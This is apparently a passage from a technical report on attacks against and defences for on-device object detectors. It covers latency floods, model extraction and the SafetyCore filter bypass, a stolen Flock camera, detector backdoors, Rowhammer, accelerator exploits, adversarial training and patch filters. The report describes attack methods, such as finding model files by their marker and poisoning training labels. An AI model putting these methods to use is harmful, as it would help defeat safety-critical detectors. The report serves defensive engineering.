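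A cap on new boxes also doesn't limit the number of old tracks. ByteTrack kept unmatched tracks for 30 frames in these tests, so a cap of 40 boxes per frame could still let about 1,200 tracks accumulate. TrackShield, a defence by four of the same researchers, works inside the tracker to prevent this. It limits the boxes that enter each matching stage, restricts new tracks when it detects an anomaly, and removes tracks that are probably phantoms. It was designed to counter SlowTrack, and *TrackFlood* notes that nobody has yet evaluated it with detectors that don't use NMS.

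A cap on the number of boxes protects only the steps that come after it. One of the EVADE defences lowered the maximum number of boxes leaving NMS from 300 to 10. During an attack, NMS then output only 6 to 8 boxes, but it had already compared all the candidates. In an NMS-based pipeline, this setting therefore protects the tracker but not NMS.

### Energy, heat and battery life

An attack that never causes a late frame may still drain the battery or heat the device. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which such attacks drained phone batteries. Most of the large effects in the literature come from models whose number of steps depends on the input, such as translators. Attacks on image classifiers can also reduce the number of zeros inside the network, which some chips skip to save energy. Gu and colleagues cite a later study in which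 these attacks increased energy use by at most about 3%.

An attacker has little to gain from a transformer detector that runs on every frame. The risk is greater for a wearable that saves power by sleeping. Suppose a small detector wakes the main one, and the device draws 2 watts while the main detector runs and 0.1 watts while it sleeps. If the main detector normally runs 10% of the time, the device averages 0.29 watts, and a 1 watt-hour battery lasts almost three and a half hours. An attacker who uses phantom objects to keep the main detector running raises the average to 2 watts and empties the battery in 30 minutes.

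Heat can make frames late by causing the processor to lower its clock speed. If the speed drops by 30%, a detector that took 25 milliseconds takes about 36 and misses the 33-millisecond deadline on every frame. Laboratory timings often exclude this effect. *TrackFlood* locked the board's clocks in its highest power mode, which makes comparisons more reliable but gives a manufacturer little information about how glasses would perform in hot weather.

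Neither *TrackFlood* nor Wang and colleagues measured power, temperature or battery life, and neither tested a wearable, so the manufacturer has to measure these on the finished device in its casing. It should play normal and attacked video for at least an hour each, starting from the same battery charge and room temperature, and record power, chip temperature, surface temperature and frame times.

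### The timing test

The deadline should be based on when the warning must arrive, which then determines the time allowed per frame. The forklift example allowed half a second before braking. If the brakes take 200 milliseconds to respond, the signal must reach the truck within 300 milliseconds of the first frame that shows the person. The warning requires three detections. At 30 FPS, the third frame is captured 67 milliseconds after the first, which leaves 233 milliseconds for processing. If the pipeline slows to 10 FPS, the third frame comes after 200 milliseconds, which leaves only 100.

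Software timers miss delays in the camera and in the output. To include them, the tester can switch on a lamp when a picture of a person appears on a screen in front of the device's camera, while filming the lamp and the device's warning light with a high-speed camera. For spoken warnings, a microphone can record the start of the sound. Software timers are still needed to show which stage became slower. They must wait for the GPU to finish, because otherwise the program may record when it sent the work to the GPU.

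The test should run on the release version of the device, in its normal power mode and with all its other software running. The following inputs cover ordinary and deliberate overload.

| Input | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Empty and typical scenes | Establish the normal times |
| The busiest real scene, such as a station entrance or a shift change | Test the tracker with many real objects |
| One picture tiled into a grid of 1 to 100 objects | Check that the detector's time is constant |
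| Video with random noise, then with a flood attack, at 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255 | Measure what an attacker can achieve at each budget |
| 300 artificial boxes per frame, fed straight to the tracker at new positions each time | Approach the tracker's worst case |

The last input can be produced without attacking the detector. RT-DETR outputs at most 300 boxes, so if the tracker can handle 300 scattered boxes in every frame, a stronger perturbation is unlikely to overload it. A tracker that keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames could accumulate up to 9,000 of them. Each overload should therefore last well beyond that period, until the number of tracks stops growing. The tester should then switch back to normal video and measure how long the pipeline takes to recover.

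Average latency can hide late frames. The 99th-percentile latency, which 99% of frames stay within, is also a weak criterion on its own, because at 30 FPS the remaining 1% amounts to 18 frames per minute. The tester should also record the slowest frame, the share of late frames, how late they were, and the longest run of late frames. One late frame rarely delays a warning by much, but ten in a row can delay it by a third of a second. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the increase in the share of late frames as a difference instead of a ratio. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is tenfold but hardly matters, and the ratio is undefined if no frame was late before the attack.

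These measurements need long recordings. With 593 frames, as in *TrackFlood*, the 99th percentile depends on only the six slowest. Even if none of the 593 is late, the true share of late frames could be as high as 0.5% at 95% confidence, or about nine per minute at 30 frames per second. That estimate assumes independent frames, but successive frames resemble each other, so the uncertainty is larger. Ten runs of ten minutes provide 180,000 frames per input and show whether the result varies from run to run.

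The tester should also count missed people and phantom warnings in every run, since a cap or a faster tracker may meet the deadline by discarding a person it should report. A team that adds a cap should repeat the attack with phantoms optimised to outrank real people. The limits for late frames should depend on what the device does after a missed deadline, because a truck that slows down automatically can tolerate more late frames than glasses that give no warning.

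## Protecting the model and the device from copying and tampering

The results of the tests described so far apply only if the device runs the engine its makers released. An attacker who can open the case or run software on the device may be able to copy or replace that engine. Copying it makes white-box attacks possible, and a replacement can be made to fail on any input the attacker chooses.

### Four ways to copy a model

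A model usually ships as a file that a general-purpose inference engine reads, whereas conventional software ships as compiled instructions. Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, point out that only a few such engines are in wide use, most of them open source, and that each has a recognisable file format. TensorFlow Lite files, for example, contain the characters "TFL3" starting at the fifth byte. An attacker can unpack an app and search for such markers to find the model. Compiling the model doesn't reliably hide it. Huang and colleagues describe REDLC, a tool that analyses executables compiled with TVM and rebuilds a model that an attacker can retrain.

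A developer can encrypt the model file, but the device must decrypt it before running it. Someone with administrator rights on their own phone can intercept the function that loads the model and save the decrypted copy. This also works on models the app downloads at each start. Other programs may also be able to read data left in memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw in some Apple, AMD and Qualcomm graphics processors that exposed one program's data to another through the chip's local memory.

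Side channels are physical traces of a computation, such as its power consumption or its use of the processor's cache. In one attack described in Huang and colleagues' survey, the attackers inferred a model's architecture from a phone's power consumption, without installing any code on the phone. Knowing the architecture may be enough to copy the model if its weights came from a public one. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), another survey, cites BarraCUDA, a paper reporting that edge GPUs leak the weights as well.

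Finally, an attacker can train a substitute g on the device's own answers f(x):

$$\min_{g}\;\sum_i L\big(g(x_i),\,f(x_i)\big)$$

A camera's owner can collect training data for a copy of its detector by pointing the camera at images on a screen and recording the output. At five images per second, the camera would label about 118,000 images, the size of COCO's training set, in under seven hours. Glasses that only announce "person ahead" give an attacker much less to learn from than an interface that returns boxes and scores.

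Huang and colleagues note that custom encryption and unusual frameworks can make extracting a model laborious. But a manufacturer ships the same model to thousands of customers, and any one of them can publish a copy, so the safe assumption is that attackers can read it.

### SafetyCore, from file to working attack

SafetyCore is an Android service that Google introduced in November 2024 to classify sensitive pictures on the phone. Google Messages uses it to blur nudity. Guyomard and colleagues at Skyld AI extracted its model from a Pixel 6. The model was an unencrypted TensorFlow Lite file among the service's downloads, and they found it by its "TFL3" marker.

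The file could run the model but not compute gradients, so the researchers converted it to PyTorch with REOM, a tool that also turns the 8-bit weights back into approximate real numbers. They found that the model accepted colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and gave four scores between 0 and 1, and that explicit pictures pushed some scores above 0.5. This suggested that Google had trained it with binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for independent yes-or-no labels, so the researchers used that loss in a PGD attack. Their published script allows each colour value to change by up to 0.01 by default, or about 2.5 of 255 intensity steps, and runs 100 rounds.

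Google Messages blurred all three harmless pictures that had been altered using the converted model. The rounding that separates the converted model from the deployed one therefore did not stop these alterations from working.

The paper claims that an attacker can bypass the filter completely, "regardless of the input", but its evidence is weaker than that. It shows only three examples, all false alarms, and gives no success rate. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not show an explicit picture that escapes the blurring. The same method should produce such pictures if given a different target, but three examples can't show that it works on every picture.

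Encrypting the model would have stopped the file search, but not an attacker who intercepted the model as it loaded. Running the whole model in protected hardware would have made that interception much harder too. Neither defense would have stopped an attack built on a substitute model. Only making the model harder to fool would help against that attack.

### A camera taken down from its pole

*Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software* (Cox, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a group called stegan0gram took apart a single stolen roadside camera made by Flock Safety, a US maker of licence plate readers, and copied almost all the data inside. The group gave the files to journalists and said it was publishing its method so that others could repeat it.

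A Flock camera's Android system had several unencrypted storage areas, according to *Why just destroy them* (Constantin, 2026), although Flock had described its cameras as protected by on-device encryption. One of these areas held a key that unlocked another area containing much of the camera's video and still images. The most sensitive storage stayed mostly encrypted.

Tom's Hardware's *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials* reports that the camera held 27,321 short video clips. Over 21 days, it took about 1.6 million images and detected around 50,200 vehicles and 11 people. The detection of people, vehicles, bicycles and plate-like shapes ran on the camera, and Flock's servers read the plates.

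The hackers also got the detection models. Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera* reports that WIRED ran the models on its own test footage, where they detected a person in a selfie. Anyone with the files can therefore try patterns against these models without going near a working camera. Flock said that removing the camera was illegal and that nobody had reported the problem through its official channels.

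In 2025, the security researcher Jon Gaines documented flaws in a Flock reader that could give an attacker full control of the system. Flock replied that exploiting them required physical access. That is weak reassurance when an attacker can reach a camera on a public pole or steal a pair of glasses.

### How much secrecy is worth

Keeping a detector secret does not fully protect it, because perturbations and patches made on other models often work on it too, especially if the manufacturer started from a public model. Research on defences nevertheless concentrates on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works. About a quarter of the attack papers concerned intellectual property, compared with half of the defence papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers addressed them.

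For the two example devices, preventing tampering should take priority over preventing copying. A copied model costs the manufacturer money and helps an attacker design patterns that fool it, but an altered model can miss every pedestrian. Recorded images still need encryption, because a thief can use them to harm the people they show without fooling any detector.

### Altering the model, its inputs or its files

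The simplest way to tamper with a model is to replace its file. More careful attackers keep the detector working normally except when a trigger appears. Huang and colleagues describe DeepPayload, which unpacks a model, adds a branch that recognises the trigger and rebuilds the file. Another attack, TYPHON, rewrites selected weights without any training. In both cases, the attacker still has to get the altered file onto the victim's device.

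An attacker with access to the training data does not have that problem, because the manufacturer installs the backdoor itself. Suppose the attacker adds a symbol t to some training images of people and deletes the people from the labels. The detector then learns to minimise

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L\big(f(x),\,y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in P} L\big(f(x\oplus t),\;y\setminus\text{person}\big)$$

where D is the normal data, P is the set of poisoned images and x ⊕ t is an image with the symbol added.

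One-to-one matching makes this attack straightforward in a DETR-style detector. When the person is missing from the labels, the matching assigns "no object" to the query that found them, and training then suppresses that query whenever the symbol is present. Because attention carries information across the image, the symbol might not have to be on the person. A sticker on the warehouse wall could make the detector miss people throughout the zone, although only an experiment on the actual model could show how reliably.

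Ordinary tests will miss such a backdoor, and signing the model doesn't help because the manufacturer would sign the backdoored version. The team has to control who can change its training data, keep a record of every version, and check labels independently. It should apply the same care to downloaded weights, which may also contain the backdoors that quantisation activates.

**Model files can carry ordinary malware.** PyTorch has traditionally stored weights in Python's pickle format, and Python's standard loader can run commands hidden in these files. Recent PyTorch versions load only weights by default, but old scripts may still use the unsafe method. The danger is greatest on the developer's computer, where malicious code could reach the training data or the key that signs updates. Developers should open unfamiliar files on an isolated machine and convert them to a format that contains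 only data.

**An attacker can also change the model's input without altering the model file, so checking that file would not reveal the attack.** The camera driver runs with the operating system's privileges and handles every frame, so a malicious driver could freeze the picture or remove people from it. Huang and colleagues describe an attack in which researchers repackaged Android apps with altered code for resizing, rotating or normalising images.

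### Flipping bits in memory

The weights can also change after the device has loaded an intact file. Repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect known as Rowhammer. An attacker can trigger it with an ordinary program, without permission to write to the detector's memory.

The damage from a flipped bit depends on the number format. If the quantisation step is 0.01, an 8-bit weight of 0.37 is stored as the integer 37. Flipping its top bit turns it into −91, or −0.91. In FP16, flipping the top bit of the exponent multiplies the same weight by 65,536, to about 24,000. A change that large would probably make the detector fail visibly, but flipping the second-lowest exponent bit raises the weight to only 1.48, which could be much harder to notice.

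Johnivan (2025), in *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, describes a bit-flip attack, developed by a team at George Mason University, that could let an attacker take control of an AI system. Nobody had seen criminals use it. Flipping bits can also slow a detector, as 31 flips did in the earlier latency study.

Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, though it adds cost and some boards lack it. Software can also recheck the weights while the detector runs. At 30 frames per second, a device that spreads the check of an 80-megabyte model over one minute has to check about 44 kilobytes per frame.

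### Accelerators that reach beyond an app's permissions

An operating system normally prevents one app from reading another's memory. AI accelerators can undermine this separation because they read and write memory directly. In May 2026, researchers from New York University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, published *Speed Kills*, a study of accelerators from Google, NVIDIA, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. On six of the seven, a malicious app could make the accelerator perform privileged operations for it, which is known as a confused deputy attack. *Speed Kills* estimates that the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and over 100 million devices.

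Slides from PurS3 Lab on attacks of this type describe how the app, the operating system's kernel and the accelerator share an area of memory for speed. The app writes commands there and submits them through the driver, which gives the accelerator access to the memory pages it needs. If neither the driver nor the hardware checks the addresses properly, a malicious command can direct the accelerator to memory that the app itself is not allowed to access.

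The researchers found these flaws with DeputyHunt, a framework that uses a language model to help analyse each accelerator's software by reading the code and running it. The vendors have acknowledged the findings.

This kind of attack could bypass many of the protections described below, because it changes memory after the device has checked its files. Glasses that rely on a phone are more exposed than a dedicated camera, because phone owners install third-party apps. In the warehouse, an intruder would first have to get code running on the camera. The change to memory can be small. PurS3 Lab's exploit needed to corrupt only four bytes in a running program's memory.

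Manufacturers should ask the chip vendor whether the chip they use is affected and which driver version fixes the problem. They should also let only the detection program open the accelerator, and configure the memory controller so that the accelerator can reach only its own buffers.

### Controls from power-on to update

The overheads in the table are estimates for a detector with 40 million parameters in FP16, which takes up 80 megabytes. They are based on a processor that can check or decrypt one gigabyte per second and a camera that sends 1,920 by 1,080 frames at 10 bits per pixel. A manufacturer should replace these estimates with measurements from its own device.

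| Control | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Secure boot | About 2 seconds at start-up to check a 2-gigabyte system in full |
| Signed model and thresholds | 80 milliseconds each time the model loads |
| Encrypted storage | Another 80 milliseconds per load; more for recorded video |
| Trusted execution | At least 80 megabytes of protected memory; far slower frames if the protected area can't use the accelerator |
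| Attestation | One signature and one network exchange per check |
| Authenticated sensor data | 2.6 milliseconds per frame without dedicated hardware |
| Rollback-safe updates | Space for a second copy, from 80 megabytes for the model to 2 gigabytes for the system |

**Secure boot** starts from code in the chip's read-only memory. This code checks the signature of the next program before running it, that program checks the operating system, and so on up to the detector. If an attacker replaces software in storage, the device won't start it. Secure boot doesn't keep anything secret or stop an attack on software that is already running.

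A device's protections depend on its start-up code, which can also have flaws. The New Indian Express reports that Kaspersky found one in several Qualcomm chipsets, including some used in industrial and automotive products. The flaw could expose stored data and sensors and, in some cases, give an attacker full control. Because this kind of code is normally fixed in the chip, a manufacturer may be unable to repair it with an update.

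According to a survey of microcontrollers cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, secure boot and blocking memory read-out are practical even on the smallest devices, but obfuscation and standard network encryption are too demanding.

**Signed models and thresholds** extend this check to the files that determine what the detector reports. The signature should cover the weights, class names, image preparation settings, confidence threshold and tracker rules together. An attacker can suppress most warnings without changing the weights, either by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 or by swapping the labels "person" and "pallet". The signature stops such changes to stored files, but not bit flips or accelerator attacks after loading.

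**Encrypted storage** protects the model and recordings if a thief removes the memory chip or copies it. A roadside camera has to restart by itself after a power cut, with nobody there to type in a password. The key must therefore be on the device, as it was in Flock's camera, but in a security chip that releases it only after a successful secure boot. Each device should also have its own key, so that breaking into one does not unlock the recordings on the others. Once the detector is running, an attacker with sufficient privileges may still copy the decrypted model from memory.

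**Trusted execution** closes part of that gap by running the model in an area that even the main operating system can't read. Arm's TrustZone is a common example. Detection can be slow, though, because the detector has to run on the CPU if the protected area has no access to the accelerator. DETR took about a second per frame when most of its transformer ran on a host processor.

Some designs protect only part of the model and disguise the remaining weights. Huang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, an attack that broke such a scheme for language models by matching the disguised weights with public ones. A detector adapted from public weights might be vulnerable in the same way.

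Accelerators can instead encrypt everything they keep in external memory. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) describes designs that also attach a check value to each block of data to detect any change. An 8-byte value for every 64-byte block adds 10 megabytes to an 80-megabyte model.

An attacker could still replace a block with an older one and its valid check value, such as data from a frame without the pedestrian. To prevent this, the chip combines the check values in pairs, repeats this with the results until a single value remains, and stores that value internally. For 1.25 million blocks, this tree has 21 levels. Reading every level on each access would be slow, so much of the research tries to reduce these extra reads. Even if the memory were completely protected, an attacker could still use side channels or repeated queries.

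**Attestation** lets another machine check what a device is running. The other machine sends a random number, and the device returns it with the fingerprints of its software and model, signed with a key in its hardware. The forklift's controller could ignore a camera that fails this check, and a phone could do the same for a pair of glasses. Attestation detects outdated software and altered software that secure boot missed.

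Attestation normally covers a device's state at one moment, so an attack that begins afterwards may go unnoticed until the next check. Attestation keys and hardware can also fail. The New Indian Express reports that ETH Zurich researchers found a way to forge attestations on AMD's EPYC server processors, a flaw AMD has since patched.

**Authenticated sensor data** protects the link from the camera. The camera module shares a secret key k with the processor and adds a check value to every frame:

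$$\tau_n=\text{MAC}_k\big(n\,\|\,t_n\,\|\,x_n\big)$$

Here x is the frame, n is its number, t is the time of capture, and MAC is a function that nobody can compute without the key. This prevents two attacks discussed earlier. An intruder who makes small pixel changes can't produce the matching value, and one who freezes the picture by repeating an old frame can be detected from the frame's number and time.

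The image signal processor changes every pixel, so frame signatures have to be checked before that stage, and later stages need separate protection. A malicious device driver with access to the signing key could sign false frames. The camera should also authenticate its messages to the forklift, because an intruder who can forge a "crossing clear" message does not need to fool the detector.

**Rollback-safe updates** stop attackers from reinstalling an old version with a known weakness. The device stores the lowest permitted version number in a hardware counter that can only increase, and it rejects any version below that number. A signature check alone would accept the old version, because its signature is still valid.

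Updates can also fail without an attack, for example when the battery runs out. The device should install the new version beside the old one, restart, and run the detector on a few stored pictures with known answers. It should raise the permitted version number only after this test succeeds, because raising it earlier would make the old version unusable. None of this helps if an intruder steals the signing key, so the manufacturer should keep that key in dedicated hardware, away from the computers that build the software, and require two people to approve each release.

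A device with all seven controls working will still process a printed patch as a normal part of the scene. The camera signs the frame correctly, the right model processes it, and the wearer receives the wrong answer over a secure link. Bitdefender reports that Bill Swearingen, founder of SIXCYBER, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a computer-generated pattern and drove it past a working Flock camera. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen didn't need to open the camera or alter its software. He ran the test himself with a single car, so it gives no reliable success rate.

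## Making the detector harder to fool

None of the controls on the device stops a printed pattern, so the detector itself has to become harder to fool. A team can do this in three ways. Adversarial training trains the detector on attacked images, which takes days on server GPUs but adds nothing to the time per frame. Patch removal runs extra software on each frame to find and cover suspicious regions. Certified defences run the detector on many altered copies of a frame and combine the outputs, which gives a mathematical guarantee but takes about a hundred times as long.

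### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attacker's search inside the training loop:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, PGD searches for the perturbation δ that increases the current detector's loss the most. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the attacked images. The old perturbations are less effective against the updated weights, so the next step computes new ones.

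Ten rounds of PGD per weight update make training many times slower. "Free" adversarial training saves most of that time by using one backward pass to compute the gradients for both weights and pixels. It updates both together and reuses each batch several times. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) report in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that free training made detectors about as robust as full PGD training, for which they give a training time of 20×.

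They also started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The table shows their results on COCO for DN-DETR, a DETR variant that trains faster. The attack used 20 rounds of PGD on the class scores with a budget of 4/255.

| Training | AP50, clean | AP on small objects, clean | AP50 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.9 | 19.4 | 0.2 |
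| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 44.8 | 10.7 | 18.4 |
| Adversarial, robust backbone | 49.1 | 12.5 | 27.7 |

Even with the robust backbone, the detector lost a fifth of its clean AP50 and more than a third of its accuracy on small objects. Glasses with this detector would miss distant cyclists more often in everyday use and would still miss most objects under attack.

The backbone affected robustness more than the rest of the detector did. Replacing ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network of similar size, raised AP50 to 52.0 on clean images and 32.0 under attack. Li, Chen and Hu then deepened the backbone and halved the transformer encoder from six layers to three, which raised both scores by about another point and kept the speed at 20 FPS on an RTX 3090. For a robust detector on a small board, shrinking the encoder is therefore a better first step than shrinking the backbone.

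The same study retested an earlier defence, AARD, whose developers had reported 41.5 AP50 under attack. With smaller PGD steps and the same budget, AARD's score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of an ordinary detector. Its component for recognising attacked images worked only when the perturbation was large.

### Training against patches

Training against small pixel changes gives limited protection against patches. Training directly on patches takes a lot of computation, because each image contains several objects and a patch can go in many places on each one. According to *IPG* (2025), this makes it impractical to generate a new patch in every training step.

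Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, avoid the search for the best position. Their method gives each object a 50% chance of receiving a patch at a random position inside its box. A fixed position would tell the detector where the box is. The method divides the patch into 64 small squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes affect the loss most. It then adds a perturbation of up to 4/255 across the whole image:

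$$\delta=\delta_{\text{patch}}\odot M+\delta_{\text{image}}$$

M is 1 in the selected squares and 0 elsewhere. The table gives AP50 for DN-DETR under digital attacks. Pixel-change training refers to the robust-backbone method of Li, Chen and Hu.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Pixel-change training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patches on all kinds of objects | 7.3 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| Patch on a person (AdvPatch) | 2.4 | 23.5 | 56.3 |
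| Patterned clothing (AdvTexture) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.8 |
| Camouflage clothing (AdvCaT) | 2.8 | 0.1 | 56.8 |

PBCAT helps a lot against patches on people, but patterned clothing still fools the detector most of the time. PBCAT training took 48 hours on eight RTX 3090 cards, compared with 32 hours for pixel-change training.

Training Faster R-CNN only on square patches did not protect it against AdvPatch. Its AP50 under that attack was 35.4, slightly below the undefended model's 37.3. Adding the whole-image perturbation raised AP50 to 72.8, and selecting squares by gradient raised it to 77.6.

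PBCAT seems to reduce clean accuracy only slightly. Faster R-CNN's AP50 for people in the Inria data set fell from 96.2 to 95.4. But Inria is an easy test, and these figures don't show how accuracy changes for small objects or other classes. PBCAT uses a robust backbone and whole-image perturbations, as Li, Chen and Hu did, so it could lose more accuracy on a harder data set.

A patch designed on an ordinary public model is much less effective against a detector trained this way. Faster R-CNN scored 90.9 AP50 with PBCAT and 31.7 without it against patches from T-SEA, an attack designed to transfer between models. Keeping the retrained weights secret is therefore worth some effort.

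Neither training study tested RT-DETR, an 8-bit model or an edge board. Li, Zhu and colleagues left out YOLO because its custom backbones had no published robust weights. RT-DETR's ResNet versions may be easier to train if their layers match the published weights. Adversarial training adds no operations, so the engine should run as fast as before. Quantisation could remove some of the robustness, as it did for the classifiers described earlier, so the team should repeat the attacks with 8-bit rounding simulated. Underload is a training method against latency attacks and doesn't replace training against patches.

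### What happens when the attacker tries again

Some teams harden a detector by making a few patches, adding them to the training images and retraining. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when the attacker responds.

In one experiment, researchers optimised a patch that hides people from YOLOv10b. They retrained the detector on COCO images containing this first-order patch, made a second-order patch against the retrained detector, and continued for several rounds. In four versions of the experiment, they made either one or three new patches per round and trained on either the newest patches or all patches so far.

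When each training round used one new patch and no older ones, patches lowered AP for people by 0.10 on average and by up to 0.16. These losses are relative to plain grey squares of the same size, which reduced AP from 0.59 to 0.52 by covering part of each person. On average, later patches lowered AP much more than first-order ones.

Using three patches per round improved the results, but detectors trained only on the newest patches became more vulnerable to some older ones. Including all earlier patches in training prevented this. More retraining generally helped, and clean AP stayed at 0.58 to 0.59. But Bayer and colleagues found that retraining only partly restored performance against the next generation of patches.

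The result is stronger evidence against retraining on a few stored patches than against adversarial training in general. PBCAT computes new perturbations throughout training, whereas each detector here was retrained on a fixed set of at most a few dozen patches. The patches also covered 75 to 90% of the shorter side of a person's bounding box during retraining but 50% in the main test, and the researchers warn that such differences may affect the results.

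Each patch took about 3.5 hours to optimise on an RTX 4090, which is practical for a manufacturer but also for an attacker, who needs only one patch that works. The team should therefore make new patches against the final detector and keep them out of training. It will have to do this itself for RT-DETR, because the study covered only YOLO models and did not test quantised versions or edge boards.

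### Finding and covering patches

A patch-removal filter produces a mask M that marks suspicious pixels, then replaces them before detection:

$$\hat{x}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot c$$

The fill c is often black. Filters differ mainly in how they find the mask. Segment and Complete (SAC) trains a network to mark patch pixels, then completes the marked area to a full patch shape so that no active edge remains. PAD looks for regions that don't fit their surroundings and traces their outlines with SAM, a general-purpose segmentation model. NutNet compares the picture with what a generative model of normal images would produce. Jedi looks for regions with high entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. Entropy ranges from 0 bits for a plain grey wall to 8 bits for a region that uses all 256 brightness levels equally.

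Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven defences on eleven detectors, using 94 types of patch. The table shows results for their DETR-type detector, which scored lowest of all the detectors when undefended. The attacks in the table were not adapted to the filters.

| Filter | Average AP50 for people | AP50 under the worst attack | Time per image |
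|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | not given | none |
| SAC | 46.3 | 20.6 | 44 ms |
| NutNet | 66.6 | 55.8 | 71 ms |
| PAD | 66.9 | 53.7 | about 30 s |

The filters help a transformer detector, at least against known attacks. But even SAC, the fastest of the defences timed, takes longer than the 33 milliseconds available per frame. On an Orin Nano, only 8 of those milliseconds are left after RT-DETR R50 runs. If the board ran SAC as fast as the benchmark's unspecified hardware did, it could run it once every six frames, with no time left for tracking. A patch could stay unmasked for up to a fifth of a second, and the old mask would be in the wrong place whenever the wearer's head moved.

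**A filter can also cover a real object.** The researchers printed 30 types of patch and photographed them at distances up to 9 metres. PAD performed worse in these tests than many filters it had outperformed in digital tests, because it often misidentified people as patches. If warnings otherwise fail 0.9% of the time, a filter that covers the obstacle in 1% of ordinary encounters would roughly double the failure rate, even if nobody attacks the device.

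The pipeline can reduce this risk by running the detector on both the original and the covered image and keeping the boxes from either. A person wrongly covered can then still be detected in the original. However, this needs a second detector pass per frame and keeps any phantom object detected in the original.

Filters also work less well against patches unlike those they were designed for. Against GNAP, which makes patches look like natural images, SAC brought no improvement and PAD raised AP50 by about 10 points. GNAP is a weaker attack, however, as detectors without a filter averaged 73.5 AP50 under GNAP and 36.6 under T-SEA. With SAC, AP50 was only 4.2 against one unfamiliar type of adversarial clothing, but it rose to 71.3 after SAC was retrained on a more varied set of patches that still excluded that type. This is a good reason to retrain SAC on a wide range of patches before testing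 it.

### Attacks adapted to the filter

Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed SAC with an adaptive attack. LGS, a filter that smooths areas with sharp pixel changes, was also easy to bypass because the attacker could make the patch smoother. PAD remained fairly robust, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of computing useful gradients through SAM. An attacker might get around that difficulty by using a simpler substitute for SAM or a gradient-free search.

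Li, Zhu and colleagues adapted their attacks to each filter on Faster R-CNN. These are the AP50 scores for people:

| Defence | Patch on a person | Patterned clothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| LGS | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| NAPGuard, a trained patch detector | 47.0 | 2.2 |
| SAC | 57.1 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| PBCAT training | 77.6 | 60.2 |

The paper describes SAC as the best defence without adversarial training, but Jedi scores higher against patches in the paper's table. None of the filters worked against patterned clothing. Such clothing covers most of the person, so a mask that covered the pattern perfectly would hide the person as well.

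*DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace patches with harmless content instead of blacking them out. It reports strong results against both attacks that hide objects and attacks that create phantom ones, as well as resistance to adaptive attacks. The generated content may disturb the detector less than a black rectangle does, but the generator could also paint over a real obstacle. Diffusion models normally run a large network several times per image, so *DisPatch* is a poor fit for glasses.

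The benchmark and the adaptive tests don't cover 8-bit engines or edge boards. Quantising the filter as well would save time, but it could shift the mask, so the team would need to test the whole quantised pipeline.

### Guarantees against small changes

Certified defences guarantee a result against every attack within a stated limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Chiang and colleagues introduced one for detectors in 2020, called median smoothing. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the detector on each and takes the median of each box coordinate. For noise with standard deviation σ, the guarantee is

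$$q_{\Phi(-\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)\;\le\;\text{median}(x+\delta)\;\le\;q_{\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma)}(x)\qquad\text{for all }\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon$$

Here q_p(x) is the value below which a fraction p of the unattacked image's results fall, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = σ, the two fractions are 16% and 84%. If the left edge of a cyclist's box lies below pixel 196 in 16% of the noisy copies and below pixel 205 in 84%, no attack within the limit can move the median outside the range from 196 to 205. These bounds are estimates, so using only 100 copies adds a margin of error. If more than 16% of the copies miss the cyclist, the guarantee no longer rules out a missed detection.

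The limit applies to ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes, and it is very small. A 640 by 640 colour image has 1,228,800 values. Changing each by 8/255 gives

$$\|\delta\|_2=\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{1{,}228{,}800}\approx 34.8$$

Noise with σ = 0.25 is already heavy for a detector, yet the guarantee covers only changes up to ε = 0.25. An attacker who spread that change evenly across the image could alter each value by only a seventeenth of an intensity step. A printed patch changes the image far more, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

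Median smoothing is also too slow for live warnings. In the earlier timing tests, RT-DETR-L took about 14 milliseconds per frame on an AGX Orin. At that speed, 100 noisy copies take 1.4 seconds, or 42 times the 33 milliseconds available. A forklift moving at 3 metres per second travels 4.2 metres in that time. Processing the copies in batches may help, but probably won't make smoothing 42 times faster.

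### Guarantees against patches

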